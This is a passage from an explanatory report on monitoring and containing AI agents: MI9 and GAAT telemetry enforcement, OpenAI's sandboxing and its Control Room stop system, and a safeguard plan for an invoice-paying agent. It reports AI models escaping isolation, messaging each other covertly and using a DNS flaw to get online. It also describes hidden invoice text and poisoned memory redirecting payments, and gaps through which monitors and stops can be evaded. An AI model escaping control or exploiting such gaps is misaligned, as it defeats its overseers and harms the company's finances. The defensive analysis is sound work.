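MI9 detects many violations with state machines like those described earlier. In the paper's example, an agent calls a bank-transfer tool and the state machine enters a "pending approval" state. If a manager doesn't approve within 60 seconds, MI9 may record a violation and pass it to the system that chooses a containment level. This protects the money only if the transfer waits for approval.

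How strictly MI9 responds depends partly on its Agency-Risk Index. An assessor gives the agent twelve scores from 0 to 3, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity, and divides the total by 36. A rough assessment of the invoice agent might give it 5 points for autonomy, 2 for adaptability and 6 for continuity, for an index of 13/36 ≈ 0.36, in the second-lowest of four tiers. The index measures how independently an agent operates, so an agent that sorted newsletters in the same way would get the same score. The paper's appendix lets a company account for financial exposure separately, which is advisable when using MI9 for payments.

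MI9 was much better at detecting violations than at stopping them. In the tests where it detected nearly every violation, it blocked only 57.8% of attempts. OpenTelemetry with a policy checker blocked 11.6%, and LangSmith with the same checker blocked 2.0%. These figures come from the same synthetic traces as the detection rates, so they are weak evidence about real agents. They suggest, though, that even an overseer with a nearly complete record would need other ways to prevent much of the harm.

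MI9 assumes that it receives at least the agent's actions. If an event arrives too late, the state machine processes it anyway and may miss a violation. Wang and colleagues chose this because they think halting legitimate work is often worse than occasionally missing a violation. MI9 therefore tends to fail open in this situation, the opposite of what the invoice company needs.

The company couldn't use the first two levels without the vendor's help, but it could approximate the other two through the payment service. The service could refuse all but the smallest payments, or report payments to the agent as successful without sending them to the bank. The second option would let the company see what a hijacked agent tried next without risking any money, but an employee would have to pay the real suppliers by hand in the meantime.

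### GAAT's escalating interventions

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes GAAT, a system for overseeing groups of agents. GAAT extends OpenTelemetry's spans with labels for the type of data involved, how sensitive it is, which country's rules apply and which agents have handled it. It signs each event cryptographically, which makes forgeries easier to detect. It then checks the events against 25 policies and responds at one of five levels: allow, alert, flag, redirect or quarantine.

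Repeated violations raise the level:

level = min(4, b + ⌊h/k⌋)

In this formula, b is the starting level for the violation, h is the number of recent violations by the same agent, and k is the number of violations needed to go up one level. The half-brackets mean rounding down. If k is 2, a violation that would normally produce an alert (level 1) leads to a redirect (level 3) after four recent violations, because 1 + 4/2 = 3. An agent that commits more than 3k violations in a quarter of the usual time window goes straight to quarantine, and only a person can release it. Quarantine cancels the agent's tool credentials, removes the agent from the message system and blocks its network connections.

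Pathak and Jain tested GAAT on five agents that handled online orders containing EU customers' personal data. They ran 500 operations ten times, with 25 deliberate violations in each run, such as sending data to a forbidden country or acting without consent.

| System | Violations prevented |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry with a dashboard | 27.1% |
| Cedar, which applies access rules | 76.8% |
| NeMo Guardrails, which checks each agent separately | 78.8% |
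| A central gateway | 89.4% |
| GAAT | 98.3% |

GAAT's main advantage is that it follows data from one agent to the next. Suppose an order agent passes a customer's details to a shipping agent, which passes them to an analytics agent in the United States. Each transfer can look acceptable by itself. The other systems ran without GAAT's record of who had handled the data, so the test probably measures the value of that record more than the value of the escalation levels. A separate test supports having several levels. When Pathak and Jain limited GAAT to allowing or denying, false positives rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because it had to deny borderline cases.

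The GAAT paper also reports 99.7% prevention on 12,000 realistic traces, which it considers more representative of live use. About 37 violations got through, or 0.3% of the traces. But the prevention rate is supposed to be a share of violations, and many of the traces may not have contained one. If one trace in twenty did, as in the first test, there were about 600 violations and GAAT prevented about 94% of them.

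GAAT intervened a median of 127 milliseconds after a recorded step ended. An intervention at that point can stop data from reaching the next agent, but if the step was a payment, the bank may already have the order.

The most relevant results for incomplete records come from attacks on the telemetry itself.

| Attack | If GAAT can't verify an event | Attacks that got through | Loss of availability |
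|---|---|---|---|
| Forged events | Fail closed | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Forged events | Fail open | 18.4% | None |
| Omitted events | Fail closed | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Omitted events | Fail open | 7.7% | None |

Failing closed sharply reduced the damage from forged events. Against omitted events, it apparently had no benefit and still reduced availability by 11.5%. This is odd because GAAT detected 92.3% of omissions, so failing closed should have blocked some actions that failing open allowed. The paper gives no explanation. The table may include only omissions that GAAT didn't detect, which would get through in either mode.

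GAAT learned to detect omissions from the usual order of events in 8,000 normal traces, collected over 12 hours. It missed some omissions, mainly because agents retried a task or used a backup method in ways it had no examples of. A company that has just installed an agent wouldn't have such traces yet, and a company using a vendor's agent might never get them.

GAAT can also quarantine an honest agent. Pathak and Jain calculated that this should happen at most 3.08% of the time, assuming errors in the telemetry are independent. The rate was higher in about 16% of their 10,000 simulations because errors tended to occur together. Real outages are likely to raise the rate in the same way, since one failed server can corrupt many records at once.

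| Measure | What it has to see | If the agent's telemetry stops |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Each request for access | They keep working |
| Isolation | Nothing about the run | It keeps working, though nobody may notice an escape |
| Spending cap outside the agent | Each payment | It keeps working |
| Human approval | The proposed action and its effects | It works, but the reviewer has less context |
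| Reconciliation | An independent list | It finds the loss but may not find the cause |
| Path-dependent policy | The earlier steps | It may wrongly allow or wrongly block |
| MI9 | At least the agent's actions | It misses violations |
| GAAT | Signed events from the agents | It can block high-risk work if it notices the gap |

### OpenAI's containment measures

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company combines several of these measures to contain its own models. OpenAI tightened them after an incident in July, when a research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model got out through a permitted connection to an internal service that OpenAI used to fetch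 software packages. The report adds that agents that should have been separate also left each other messages there.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. Monitors check everything the frontier models produce. If a frontier model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

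An incident on 20 September shows why the automatic stop matters. An agent in training exploited a flaw in the setup of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours. Most of that time passed after OpenAI knew about the problem, so better telemetry would have made little difference.

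OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs faster, within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. The monitors send Control Room the job's number, and the model's servers reject that job's next request for output. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or is tampered with, the servers reject every request it covers until it works again.

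This design doesn't rely on researchers to build a stop button into each program, and the agent can't avoid it while the agent still needs the model. But a script the agent has already started could presumably keep running without the model. A payment can also take much less than 35 seconds, so a stop system like this couldn't replace a check before payment.

Isolation becomes less useful once a model has real work to do. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's training, on classifiers that block dangerous requests and on monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, from August, put the extra computing for safety monitoring at about 20% during development.

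### A monitoring plan for the invoice agent

The company with the invoice agent has far less control than OpenAI. Its vendor supplies only a daily list of payments. The company can't read the agent's prompts or saved notes, or inspect the server. But it controls the mail server, the supplier database and the bank account, so it can route every automatic payment through the payment service proposed earlier.

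| Threat | Best available record | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice changes the payee's account | The bank's list, compared with the supplier database; the mail server has the original invoice | Hold the payment and phone the supplier |
| A false note persists in the agent's memory | The bank's list, compared with purchase orders; the mail server may have the email behind the note | Refuse payments without a purchase order, and have the vendor erase the notes |
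| A thief steals the payment credential | The bank's list, compared with the vendor's list and the invoices on the mail server | Rely on the daily cap, and replace the credential |
| Somebody alters the payment log, or it disappears | The bank's own list | Stop automatic payments until the lists agree |

The records for the false note are the weakest. They can show that a payment broke the purchase-order rule, but the company can only guess that a note caused it. Refusing any payment that breaks the rule is the better protection because it works whatever the cause.

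The payment service should hold any payment to a new or recently changed account until an employee has confirmed the account number by phone. This also protects against somebody tricking an employee into changing the database. Suppose the agent makes 60 payments a week and two of them go to new or changed accounts. If an employee had to approve every payment, most of the 60 prompts would be routine and the employee might soon stop reading them, whereas two phone calls are easier to take seriously. The drawback is that a supplier that really has changed banks may wait an extra day or two for its money.

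Each evening, after the last payment, an employee or a simple program reconciles the lists. Suppose that on Tuesday the bank's list has 12 payments and the vendor's has 11.

1. The extra payment is for $8,700. If its account number isn't in the supplier database, the payment must have bypassed the service, and the company should freeze the account and call the bank.
2. If the account belongs to a known supplier, the vendor may have left a payment off its list, or a thief may have used the service's credential. The company looks for a matching invoice on the mail server and replaces the credential if there isn't one.
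3. Another payment, for $2,150, is on both lists but has no purchase order. The service should have refused it, so the company has a fault to repair. It also searches the supplier's earlier emails for text that might have ended up in the agent's notes.

If the vendor's list doesn't arrive, the plan fails closed by holding the next day's automatic payments. An employee can still pay urgent invoices by hand.

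The company also sets a cap of $25,000 a day on automatic payments. If it reconciles the accounts every *d* working days, the most it can lose before a check is

maximum undetected loss = $25,000 × d

Daily reconciliation limits the loss to $25,000, and reconciliation every five working days limits it to 5 × $25,000 = $125,000. Neither figure depends on how the attack works or what the vendor's logs contain.

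They do assume something outside the agent enforces the cap. Like the $10,000 approval limit, the cap can't be just an instruction in the prompt. If the vendor's server kept the count, a thief there could reset it. The payment service can enforce the cap as long as nobody has another way to pay from the account. A matching limit at the bank would protect the company even if the service failed.

The calculation assumes that the service makes no automatic payments at weekends. If it did, a weekly check would cover seven days and the limit would be $175,000. The company also has to finish each check before the next day's payments start. If an employee didn't reconcile Tuesday's payments until Wednesday afternoon, a thief could have taken $25,000 on Tuesday and another $25,000 on Wednesday.

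A lower cap would give the same protection with fewer checks. With a cap of $5,000 a day, weekly reconciliation would limit the loss to $25,000, but that cap would be too low for a company that normally pays $15,000 of invoices a day. Even the $25,000 daily cap will sometimes delay legitimate payments. If $40,000 of invoices fall due on the last day of the month, $15,000 of them will have to wait or go to the finance team.

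The limit also applies only to losses that reconciliation can detect. Suppose a real supplier delivers less than it bills for, overcharging the company by $300 a week, and every invoice matches a purchase order. Records from the bank, the vendor and the supplier database would all agree, and the company would lose $15,600 in a year. Somebody would have to count the goods to detect the loss.
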